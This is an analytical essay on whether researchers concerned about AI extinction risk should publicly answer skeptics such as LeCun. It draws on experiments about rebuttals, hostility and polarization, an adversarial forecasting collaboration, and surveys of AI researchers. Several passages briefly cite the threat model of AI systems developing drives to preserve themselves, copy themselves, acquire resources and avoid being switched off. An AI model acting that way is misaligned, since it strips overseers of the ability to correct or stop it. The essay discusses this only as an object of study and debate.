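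If this holds for AI, adding Hinton, Russell and Tegmark to a reply by Bengio would do little unless they had something new to add. The experiments varied the number of people but not the number of arguments, so a second good argument could still help. The results suggest that a crowd of opponents repeating each other under LeCun's post would persuade few onlookers. The crowd could still attract attention and annoy his admirers.

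Warning students about false balance before the discussion worked better. In the second and third experiments, some students first read a short explanation of false balance, while others read a neutral text about data protection. The warning did not mention whether the coming discussion was falsely balanced. In the second experiment, it reduced the damage to students' attitudes, their intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine. In the third, it protected intention and confidence but had no clear effect on attitudes. The warning helped whether or not an advocate replied.

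Replies had a larger effect than warnings. In the two experiments where the warning worked, its partial eta squared (roughly the share of the remaining variation in people's scores that a factor explains) was between 0.02 and 0.04, compared with between 0.06 and 0.15 for replies. A broadcaster could use both, and a warning at least does not depend on an advocate performing well.

A broadcaster could not honestly give the same warning before a debate with LeCun, because experts disagree about AI risk. It could accurately tell viewers that two or four speakers cannot represent the whole range of expert opinion, but these experiments did not test a warning that favors neither side.

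People can also use warnings against concerned researchers. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning helped participants resist when a chatbot then tried to change their views. One version added information about the particular chatbot's motives. Ng's remarks about companies' motives and LeCun's about the agenda of AI safety researchers are similar warnings, and an audience that hears them first may discount a reply before hearing it.

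### Polite and hostile replies

In *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, Schmid and Werner (2023) ran four experiments with 3,226 Americans to test how much it matters when people lose their temper in arguments on social media. Participants read a discussion on an invented platform, about vaccination in three experiments and genetically modified food in the fourth. The denier and the advocate could each be neutral or hostile. The hostile versions added insults, swear words and capital letters but kept the same arguments. In three of the experiments, some participants saw no reply.

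These results use Cohen's *d*, which is Hedges' *g* without the small-sample correction:

| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral reply, compared with no reply | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Hostile reply, compared with no reply | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Hostile reply, compared with neutral reply | −0.13 | −0.08 |

A hostile reply was clearly better than silence and only slightly worse than a polite one. Schmid and Werner had decided that a difference below 0.2 would be too small to matter, and they could rule out a larger one for intention but not quite for attitude. When the denier himself had been rude, readers were a little more willing to get vaccinated or buy genetically modified food, but this difference was also very small.

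Readers did think less of rude speakers. Hostility lowered the perceived competence of the advocate's comments by 0.80 standard deviations and the denier's by 0.95. That matters more to a researcher who wants colleagues to listen next time than to an anonymous user who replies once. If readers judge famous scientists in the same way, calling Amodei "deluded" probably reduced respect for LeCun more than it reduced his influence.

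Schmid and Betsch found a similar problem by accident. In the experiment where the technique rebuttal failed, it ended with a sentence that described the denier's claims as "not tenable". Participants who saw that rebuttal rated the advocate's character worse than those who saw the other rebuttals did. The researchers suspected that the sentence sounded too disparaging, so they replaced it in the next experiment with a recommendation to get vaccinated. One sentence in one small experiment is weak evidence, but it suggests that a reply can put readers off without swear words.

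These experiments provide no evidence about affective polarization, the larger worry about hostility, because participants gave their opinions of vaccines and modified food, not of the people who disagreed with them. Schmid and Werner warn that hostile replies may polarize people who started with moderate views. They also note that some scientists who were personally attacked during the COVID-19 pandemic became less willing to speak in public. Either effect could outweigh the small difference in persuasion between a rude reply and a polite one.

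A newer trial used a real video and found no significant benefit from any of the replies it tested. Till, Niederkrotenthaler and Naderer (2025), in *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer*, assigned 470 German-speaking adults to five groups. One group watched a video about polishing shoes. The other four watched a German influencer argue that science is built on lies. Three of those groups then saw critical comments that gave facts, attacked him personally or mixed the two, and the fourth saw no comments. Trust in scientists, support for science and belief in conspiracies did not differ significantly between the five groups.

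This result conflicts with the Erfurt experiments less than it seems to. The participants were well educated and liked science, and the video did not make them trust scientists less, so there was little lost trust for the comments to restore. The groups that saw critical comments also saw four comments praising the influencer, while the other group saw no comments at all, so the trial did not cleanly compare replying with silence. Readers did find factual comments more informative and trustworthy than personal attacks.

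Machine learning researchers might resemble this audience more than they resemble the general public. If so, a weak argument from a skeptic would do little harm and hardly need an answer. But LeCun's arguments are much better than the influencer's, so researchers might not dismiss them so easily.

Another recent study tested analogies, which both sides of the AI dispute use constantly. Little and Sulik (2025), in *How do you argue with a science denial meme?*, collected answers to "why are there still monkeys?", a question opponents of evolution ask as if it refuted the theory. Some answers explained the mistake directly, while others used an analogy modeled on the question. Americans who accepted evolution and Americans who rejected it both rated the direct explanations as clearer and more persuasive. People can be wrong about what persuades them, but the result suggests explaining why a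 machine might resist being switched off before using the coffee robot as an analogy.

### Differences that favor silence

Every participant in these experiments saw the denier's claim, whether or not anyone answered it, which is the most important difference from public arguments. This design isolates the effect of a reply but rules out amplification, so *s* is zero in the break-even rule. The experiments can show that replying is better than silence for people who have already heard the claim, but not that it is better overall.

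This omission matters more for a newspaper article answering LeCun, which could reach many people who would not otherwise have seen his post, than for a comment under the post itself. Most people who read the comment would have seen the post anyway, which is fairly close to the experiments.

As in the break-even example, everyone in the experiments saw the claim and the answer together, and the denier never replied with a better argument. In a real exchange with LeCun, *u* would probably be lower. How much lower depends partly on the platform, since a comment on his post is easier to find than an essay on someone else's website.

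The advocates for vaccination could cite a settled body of evidence and safety records. Concerned researchers can cite some relevant incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, but their main claim is about systems that do not exist yet. A topic rebuttal about AI therefore has to rely more on reasoning, which is harder to follow and easier to dispute, so it is probably less effective than one about vaccines.

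Technique rebuttals are harder to transfer to the AI debate because they assume the speaker is arguing misleadingly. A concerned researcher can fairly point out that LeCun's remarks about dominance miss the argument about subgoals. But when Marcus asks how AI could kill everyone, he is reasonably asking for a mechanism, unlike someone who demands a perfectly safe vaccine. Treating his question as a trick would be unfair and would probably irritate the onlookers the reply was meant to persuade.

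The audience in the experiments did not know Miller or the advocate who answered him. Onlookers already know of LeCun, and some will trust him because of his work on deep learning, so an unknown researcher who answers him starts at a disadvantage that the experiments did not include. Bengio and Hinton would not have this disadvantage. This is a reason for most people to leave answering LeCun to a few well-known opponents, but not for everyone to stay silent.

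Without a consensus, the experiments also support replies from either side equally. LeCun, for example, could cite them as a reason to answer Bengio.

### Differences that favor replying

The finding that debates do harm even with a reply may not hold for AI. Before the debate, the American participants in the 2019 vaccine experiments rated their intention to get vaccinated at about 80 out of 100 on average, so they had much more room to move down than up. Two thirds of the Munk Debate audience already accepted the resolution, so support there also had more room to fall than to rise, though the imbalance was smaller. A machine learning researcher who has barely thought about AI risk could end a debate more concerned than before, because the reply may contain arguments that are new to her.

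Leaving a claim unanswered may also do more harm when there is no consensus. Participants who heard only the vaccine denier still knew that the vaccine was recommended, and they had heard doctors recommend other vaccines all their lives. A student who hears only LeCun has no equally reliable authority to turn to.

The dysomeria vaccine was invented, so nobody had an opinion about it before the experiments, and both the denier and the advocate may have found people unusually easy to persuade. But polite replies also worked on a real and familiar subject, genetically modified food, where they improved attitudes by 0.65 standard deviations, compared with 0.41 in the vaccine experiment with the same design.

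The other is that the main results were measured right after the exchange. If people forget the reply sooner than the claim, the experiments overstate the benefit of replying. They could also understate it, particularly when a reply gives someone a new way of thinking about a problem, as Bengio's slow change of mind suggests.

### Experiments with claims about AI risk

None of the Erfurt experiments specifically recruited machine learning researchers. Field (2025) did so for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found them hard to persuade. He surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, most of them academic researchers, and randomly gave each person one of four short texts. Three, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, warned about dangerous technology. Aschenbrenner's described a dramatic scenario in the near future. The fourth was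 a *WIRED* article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as that people overstate catastrophic risks. Concern rose a little, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts did not differ clearly in their effects. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing. One complained about the reading: "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Mitchell and Marcus make similar objections.

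Field's experiment was too small to show whether experts hold coherent worldviews that resist change, as he suggests they may. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. The difference between two groups that size must be at least about 0.8 standard deviations for a simple comparison to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Replies in the vaccine experiments made a difference of about 0.5, and Field's experiment could easily have missed an effect that size among AI researchers. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading would help, but probably not enough.

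Newcomers seem easier to persuade. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

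| Familiarity with the subject before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Before the event, estimates did not clearly differ between people who knew more about the subject and people who knew less. Afterwards, those who knew more gave lower estimates than those who knew less. The event therefore raised the average estimate while moving newcomers and experienced people slightly apart, which is a mild form of belief polarization. But only two of the self-described experts changed their estimates at all, so the drop in the experts' estimates could well be due to chance.

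These results do not show what Soares's answers to Kestin's objections added, because no comparison group heard only the objections or only the talk. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the matched sample included about half of the roughly 180 attendees. Some may have raised their estimates out of politeness, though the survey was anonymous. Soares also helped analyze the effect of his own talk. Still, the survey is some evidence that newcomers can benefit the side concerned about AI risk.

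*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) had a better design for measuring the effect of a warning, because it randomly assigned what people read. Most participants read material that described AI systems with or without humanlike language. Another group read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks, which the researchers included to check that a single reading session could change people's views. No group read a skeptic's claim followed by an answer.

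Field's study and the Harvard survey lack that comparison too. The simplest experiment would show some machine learning researchers an argument by LeCun and others the same argument with a reply by Bengio. It would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Field sent 1,090 invitations, and 87 people got past the reading. At that rate, the experiment would take about 1,600 invitations.

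## Experiments on contact between opposing camps

Most people in the experiments on replying read a single exchange and had no side to defend, whereas some AI researchers have a side and may read LeCun's posts and the replies to them for years. Hardening, the *h* in the break-even rule, could build up as belief polarization, affective polarization or both. Social scientists have tested for each among American Democrats and Republicans, whose loyalties are probably much stronger than any among AI researchers. If contact with the other side hardens people, the effect should be easiest to see in these partisans.

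### A month of the other party's tweets

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. Participants rated their agreement with ten policy statements on a seven-point scale in October 2017 and again about six weeks later. In between, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organizations and campaign groups on the other side. It also posted an animal picture twice a day and later deleted it, so that a weekly quiz could check who had been looking at its posts.

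After a month of contact, Republicans who received the offer had become more conservative by 0.12 points on average. Democrats who received it had become more liberal by 0.02 points, which could easily be chance. The scale measured opinions about policy, not feelings about the other party, so the slight shift among Republicans is belief polarization.

The effect looks larger among Republicans who paid attention:

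| Republicans counted as taking part | People | Estimated shift to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who received the offer | 316 | 0.12 |
| Followed the account all month | 181 | 0.19 |
| Answered some of the quiz questions correctly | 121 | 0.31 |
| Answered all of them correctly | 53 | 0.60 |

Most of that growth comes from the method of calculation, which roughly divides the average effect by the share of people who took part and assumes the offer had no effect on anyone else. The 53 people with perfect scores are 17 percent of 316, and 0.12 ÷ 0.17 is about 0.7, not far from the published 0.60. The 0.60 is right only if Republicans who read some of the tweets were unaffected by them, which is hard to believe. The estimate of 0.19 for everyone who followed the account is more credible.

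The evidence for a difference between the parties is also weaker than it looks. Members of both parties moved away from the views of the account they followed, by 0.12 in one party and 0.02 in the other. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20.

These numbers give a first idea of the size of *h*. In the break-even example, hardening of a fifth of a point on a 100-point scale canceled the gain from a reply. A shift of 0.19 standard deviations is between four and five points on that scale, and it came after about 720 retweets. If every retweet had the same effect, it would take about 30 to harden someone by a fifth of a point, or about eight if people saw only a quarter of them. A heated public argument could conceivably harden someone as much as eight retweets would, so these results don't rule out a harmful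 amount of hardening, but they make a large effect from one exchange unlikely.

The accounts relayed what prominent opponents were saying and did not respond to particular claims. Bail and colleagues point out that prominent opponents are more polarized than ordinary voters, and that Republicans may have been reacting against elites. They also could not rule out that reading more about politics of any kind had caused the shift. The closest equivalent in AI would be a safety researcher reading LeCun, or a skeptic reading Yudkowsky, every day for a month. A careful reply from Bengio to one of LeCun's arguments is much less like the experiment.

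### The backfire effect after a decade of tests

Much of the fear that answering people hardens their views comes from one experiment with 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave the students a mock news article in which President Bush defended the Iraq war in words that might suggest Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some students' version added a correction, which described an official report that had found no stockpiles. Among the 33 conservatives, 64 percent of those who saw the correction agreed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with 32 percent of those who didn't see it. Among the other 97 students, the correction reduced agreement from 22 to 13 percent.

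Nyhan and Reifler thought that people who dislike a correction argue against it in their heads and can end up with more reasons for their belief than before. If so, arguing with LeCun's admirers could strengthen their views. But the result depended on a handful of conservative students, and it reversed when Nyhan and Reifler ran a simplified version with 197 students a few months later. The correction then made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction. The belief may have become less important to the war's supporters because the Bush administration had been moving to other justifications, but the wording of the experiment had also changed. Whether the article was attributed to Fox News or the *New York Times* made no detectable difference.

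Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for backfire in five experiments with more than 10,000 people and 52 political issues. They counted a correction as backfiring only if people who saw a false claim and its correction believed the claim more than people who saw the claim alone. They found no consistent sign of this. Party loyalty still mattered. They told Poynter (2016), in an interview about the early results, that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side.

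In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) argues against the popular reading of his own earlier work. He calls backfire "extremely rare in practice" and says that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate. Schmid and Betsch likewise found that replies to vaccine deniers did not backfire. A concerned researcher therefore has little reason to fear that a factual reply will make onlookers more convinced of the claim it disputes.

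Bail and colleagues' result does not contradict this. Their participants read a stream of opinion, not a correction of a particular error, and their policy preferences shifted, which Wood and Porter deliberately did not count. A person can accept that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and still think the invasion was right. Nyhan says people often take in a fact and then interpret it to suit their politics, for instance by changing whom they blame.

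He also says that factual information often moves opposing groups in parallel. If a correction lowers belief in a false claim from 60 to 50 percent in one party and from 30 to 20 percent in the other, both become more accurate but remain 30 points apart. Answering LeCun could similarly make his admirers and his critics a little more worried without bringing them closer together.

Nyhan thinks the bigger problem is that the effects of corrections fade and that corrections don't reach the people they are meant for. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the country, but by 2012 that share had fallen back to its earlier level. Before the 2016 election, only 3 percent of people who had read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Politicians also kept repeating the claims that their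 supporters liked. By the same reasoning, one good reply to LeCun would soon have less influence than his next fifty posts, at least among people who follow him but not the person who replied.

All of this research concerns facts that people could look up, unlike the chance that AI causes human extinction. It applies better to narrow errors, such as the belief that the case for AI risk requires machines with a human urge to dominate. A reply can correct that belief without settling how worried anyone should be.

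### Hostile posts and dislike of the other side

A successful correction can still leave people liking each other less. In Schmid and Werner's study, rude advocates persuaded readers almost as well as polite ones did, but readers thought less of the rude ones. To find out whether hostility changes feelings about a whole group, researchers have to measure those feelings directly.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on X during the 2024 presidential campaign, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, November 2025). They recruited Democrats and Republicans who agreed to install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation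 between the parties. Posts with at least four counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week either moving hostile posts far down the feed or adding more of them, while comparison groups kept their ordinary feeds.

Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in the experiment that removed hostile posts and 529 were in the one that added them. Afterwards they rated the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made people 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group, and seeing more made them 2.5 degrees colder. The 95 percent intervals run from almost nothing to four or five degrees. Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The extra posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but the survey after the experiment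 did not detect this effect. The effects did not detectably differ between Democrats and Republicans.

The researchers added posts that matched each reader's own politics, so this affective polarization did not come from meeting the other side's arguments. People grew colder toward their opponents after reading more of what their own side said about them. If AI disputes work similarly, a safety researcher who mocks LeCun may do the most damage among followers who already agree with her, even if no skeptic sees the post. People who advise against engaging with skeptics usually worry that onlookers will drift toward the skeptic, but the harm here would be that her followers grow colder toward skeptics.

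The effect per post must be small, because adding about 11 hostile posts a day for a week moved people by only two and a half degrees. The posts were also much nastier than most arguments about AI. LeCun calling Amodei "deluded" is hostile, but it has nothing to do with undemocratic practices and probably wouldn't have met the threshold of four features out of eight. Still, the experiment gives a practical reason to leave insults out of a reply. The hostile posts didn't even get significantly more engagement than moderate political ones.

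### Eight weeks of discussion about extinction

None of these experiments involved AI. The closest evidence is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which describes a project where people who disagreed about AI risk spent two months trying to understand why. The paper calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change those views.

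The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, had held a large forecasting tournament in 2022. AI experts in that tournament thought extinction from AI much more likely than "superforecasters" did. Superforecasters are generalists with excellent records of predicting events, usually over a year or two. Neither group persuaded the other much. Alexander, among others, suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before and hadn't had enough time to absorb them. The new project gave 22 people far more time.

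Eleven participants were skeptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The other eleven participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in effective altruism recommended this second group. The organizers looked for collaborative people on both sides.

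From April through May 2023, the participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. In the calls, each person had to summarize the other's view before the pair looked for questions that might divide them. Moderators joined most of the calls and stepped in on the forum a few times when a discussion became combative. The skeptics also read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century, and most of them questioned outside experts in three seminars. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

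They were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organizers defined this strictly, as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
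| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned participants, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned participants, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group moved more. Six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arrived. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Without a comparison group that followed the news but skipped the discussions, nobody can say how much the arguments contributed.

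Two months of close contact did not polarize participants' beliefs, but it did not produce much agreement either. Paid participants with moderators barely changed their views in 80 hours, so a few more public debates probably won't bring LeCun and Bengio to agree.

### What divided the forecasters

The participants and organizers proposed about 250 questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change people's forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Skeptics would worry more if this happened, and the concerned group would worry less if it didn't, since years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing. But learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from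 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

Part of the reason is mathematical. A consistent forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1 percent therefore can't expect more than a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a skeptic who starts at 1 percent and thinks a warning sign has a 20 percent chance of appearing. A fairly informative sign would raise the estimate to 3.4 percent if it appeared and lower it to 0.4 percent if it did not. Even good evidence usually leaves such a skeptic far from 25 percent.

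The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said that demonstrations would change their views. This suggests that a reply to a skeptic should start with real incidents where possible.

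But people can draw opposite lessons from the same incident, as LeCun and Amodei did from the Hugging Face break-in. Rosenberg and colleagues had similarly noticed that people who already expect AI to be dangerous may read more into the same answer than people who don't.

Some of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would very likely surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median estimates of 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent among the concerned. The skeptics put a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, on AI causing at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being. But the median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among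 the skeptics.

Different starting assumptions lay behind this. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants thought of the large animals that died out after humans reached their continents. Neither assumption is specific to AI, which may be why eight weeks of discussing AI hardly changed them.

A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought the outcome should worry the concerned side. The reader wrote that if an argument can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it is probably not good enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. This is reasonable, but good records over two years may not carry over to forecasts about AI and the year 2100. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to first win gold at the International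 Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025, ten years earlier than the superforecasters expected and five years earlier than the experts did.

### What the forecasters thought of each other

In a survey at the end, participants on each side could list most of the other side's main arguments. Skeptics listed the arguments that alignment is hard and that companies have reasons to be careless. Concerned participants listed the arguments that killing everyone is difficult and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. This is strong evidence against the idea that the two groups disagreed only because they hadn't listened.

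Their understanding had gaps, however. Another reader noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned side's position didn't include its first argument, that humanity survives only if many things go right. The skeptics' own first argument was that extinction happens only if many things go wrong. Each side thought the other had to explain a long chain of unlikely events, and the skeptics may never have noticed that their opponents thought this too.

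Seven of the eleven skeptics said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group, and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three were not. Some people on both sides complained of misunderstandings. One skeptic wrote that the concerned team spent too much time in "silos that lack ideological diversity". Nobody asked the participants beforehand how warmly they felt toward the other side, so the survey can't show whether affective polarization rose or fell.

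Many of the skeptics didn't think of themselves as unconcerned. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 percent and a 25 percent chance of AI killing most people. Two people can give very different estimates of the risk and still want similar precautions, which people tend to miss when they debate the number.

The project also produced some evidence that people take cues from their peers. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal surprising new evidence, though they say social pressure could also play a part. Either way, a skeptic who becomes worried may do more to persuade other skeptics than any reply from the concerned side.

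### A joint statement by rival forecasters

Two widely read accounts of AI's future appeared in April 2025. "AI 2027" described a rapid path to superintelligence within a few years, while "AI as Normal Technology" argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That November, their authors published a list of eleven things they agreed on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They say the list grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where some of them tried to find strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised that they couldn't. Nicholas Carlini, who also attended, brought the group together and wrote a first draft, which the others rewrote until it represented their views.

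A good deal of the agreement concerns "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people:

| Subject | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | It probably won't arrive before 2029, but if it came within a decade, the world would not be normal | The "AI 2027" authors' median dates run from 2030 to 2035, while the other side expects people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
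| Tests of ability | AI may match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much the scores reveal about real work |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls could contain strong AGI |
| AI that improves AI | Rapid, secret progress could be catastrophic | Whether automating AI research would cause it |

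They also want outside audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, and they oppose giving today's AI control over critical systems. A legislator can act on these positions without first deciding who is right about superintelligence.

Opponents who write down only what they all accept can still share a mistake. According to the statement in *Asterisk*, AI will probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Kestin and Soares say that AI systems were already producing new contributions to theoretical physics by March 2026, so that forecast may prove too cautious.

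They had not found a middle position either. In AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter named after the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a middle ground between the two accounts is hard to find, and that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. The statement works because it mostly avoids the distant future. The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration had to predict the year 2100, and nothing they tried resolved their disagreement about it. In the institute's earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the short term.

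### What quieter discussions cost

Both projects gave people time, removed the live audience and set them a shared task. The forecasters' job included summarizing their opponents' views, and they didn't risk losing votes by conceding a point, as a debater on stage may. In the 2019 Facebook thread, Bengio did voluntarily what the moderators later asked everyone to do. Unstructured exchanges with LeCun were often worse when nobody took on that role. But no experiment has randomly assigned pairs of opponents to a moderated call or a public argument, so it isn't clear which part of the structure matters, or whether agreeable people would have behaved well anyway.

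The participants were agreeable partly because the organizers selected for that. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration were mostly generalist forecasters, not prominent machine learning researchers, and none had a reputation like LeCun's at stake. Kapoor and Narayanan already accepted that alignment was unsolved. Getting the same results from LeCun and Yudkowsky would be much harder, even if both agreed to take part.

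The 22 forecasters also needed a lot of time. They would have spent about 1,200 hours in total if each had worked the median hours for their group, and they had no audience. Soares's event at Harvard took about an hour and reached far more people. It left the audience more worried and also more confident. According to Kestin and Soares, the share who felt very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17 to 28 percent, and confidence grew most among people who had known little about the subject. Those people may have learned something that justified the increase, but confident people are also harder to persuade later, so some of it could reflect hardened views.

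Once the results of a private discussion are published, onlookers can draw their own conclusions from them. One reader treated the superforecasters' stubbornness as evidence against AI risk. A reader of the joint statement responded more positively and was grateful that it made it harder to cite experts' disagreement as a reason to abandon caution.

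## Surveys and co-authorship data: is AI risk already a group marker among researchers?

Arguing in public would do the most lasting harm if views on AI risk had already become group markers. Strong disagreement alone doesn't show that this has happened. Two astronomers can argue for years about the age of a star and still write papers together on other subjects. Four signs would help to tell a marker from an ordinary disagreement:

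| Sign | If the belief is a group marker | If people simply disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bundling | A person's view on AI risk predicts their views on questions with no logical link to it | Views go together only where one is a reason for another |
| Cost of dissent | People hide their views and misjudge what colleagues think | People speak freely and know roughly where colleagues stand |
| Cue-taking | The same argument succeeds or fails depending on whose name is on it | The argument matters more than the name |
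| Sorting | People avoid working with the other side, even on unrelated subjects | People work with whoever shares their subject |

No study of AI researchers tests all four, and most were designed to answer other questions. Their data also predate September 2026, when Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown made the dispute much more prominent, so they would not show any increase in polarization since then.

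### Opinions that come in packages

Field, whose short readings barely changed AI experts' views, concludes from the 111 experts' ratings of nine statements that they hold one of two worldviews. Some see AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off, and they think warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control, so they think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

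These opinions are correlated, but each is also a reason to hold the others. Anyone who thinks people can always switch AI off should find the warnings overstated. If AI risk were a group marker, views on it would also correlate with opinions that have no such logical link. The survey's closest test of this is a statement that some AI systems, now or in the future, may deserve moral concern for their own sake. Fifty-seven percent of the experts agreed, and their answers were little correlated with their answers about risk.

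The averages for people in different jobs don't form neat packages either:

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always switch off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Some AI systems may deserve moral concern | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
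| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People in industry were the most inclined to call the risks overstated but the least inclined to call safety work a waste of time. If skepticism came with contempt for safety work, they should have been the most inclined to say both. The safety researchers differed from the other groups on most statements, including the one about moral concern. But their averages are all exact multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them.

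Across the whole sample, about 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. Those figures add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone can think newspapers exaggerate bird flu and still want virologists to study it. But these respondents are hard to classify as either doomers or skeptics. Some of the overlap may come from people who tend to agree with any survey statement.

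One result looks more like bundling, because a belief about engineering went with a preference about policy. Experts who wanted AI that surpasses the best human scientists to arrive soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about switching AI off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. This could be sensible, since people who trust the off switch have less reason to delay. It could also be wishful thinking, and one survey isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

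Field also clustered statements rather than people. He linked two statements if the correlation between their answers was at least 0.25, so one answer may account for as little as 6 percent of the variation in the other. The map could look much the same even if most experts held middling views on everything.

Larger surveys show researchers combining views that supposedly belong to opposite camps. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyzed 4,260 responses collected in summer 2024 from researchers who had published AI papers. About half thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, and a quarter disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent versus 1 percent) and less likely to name hype (2 percent versus 10 percent). But they were also more likely to want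 AI developed as quickly as possible, which is the opposite of what most people expect from researchers who worry about AI risk. The believers in AGI who worry about risk and those who want fast development may be different people, but in that case believing in AGI doesn't place a researcher in either camp.

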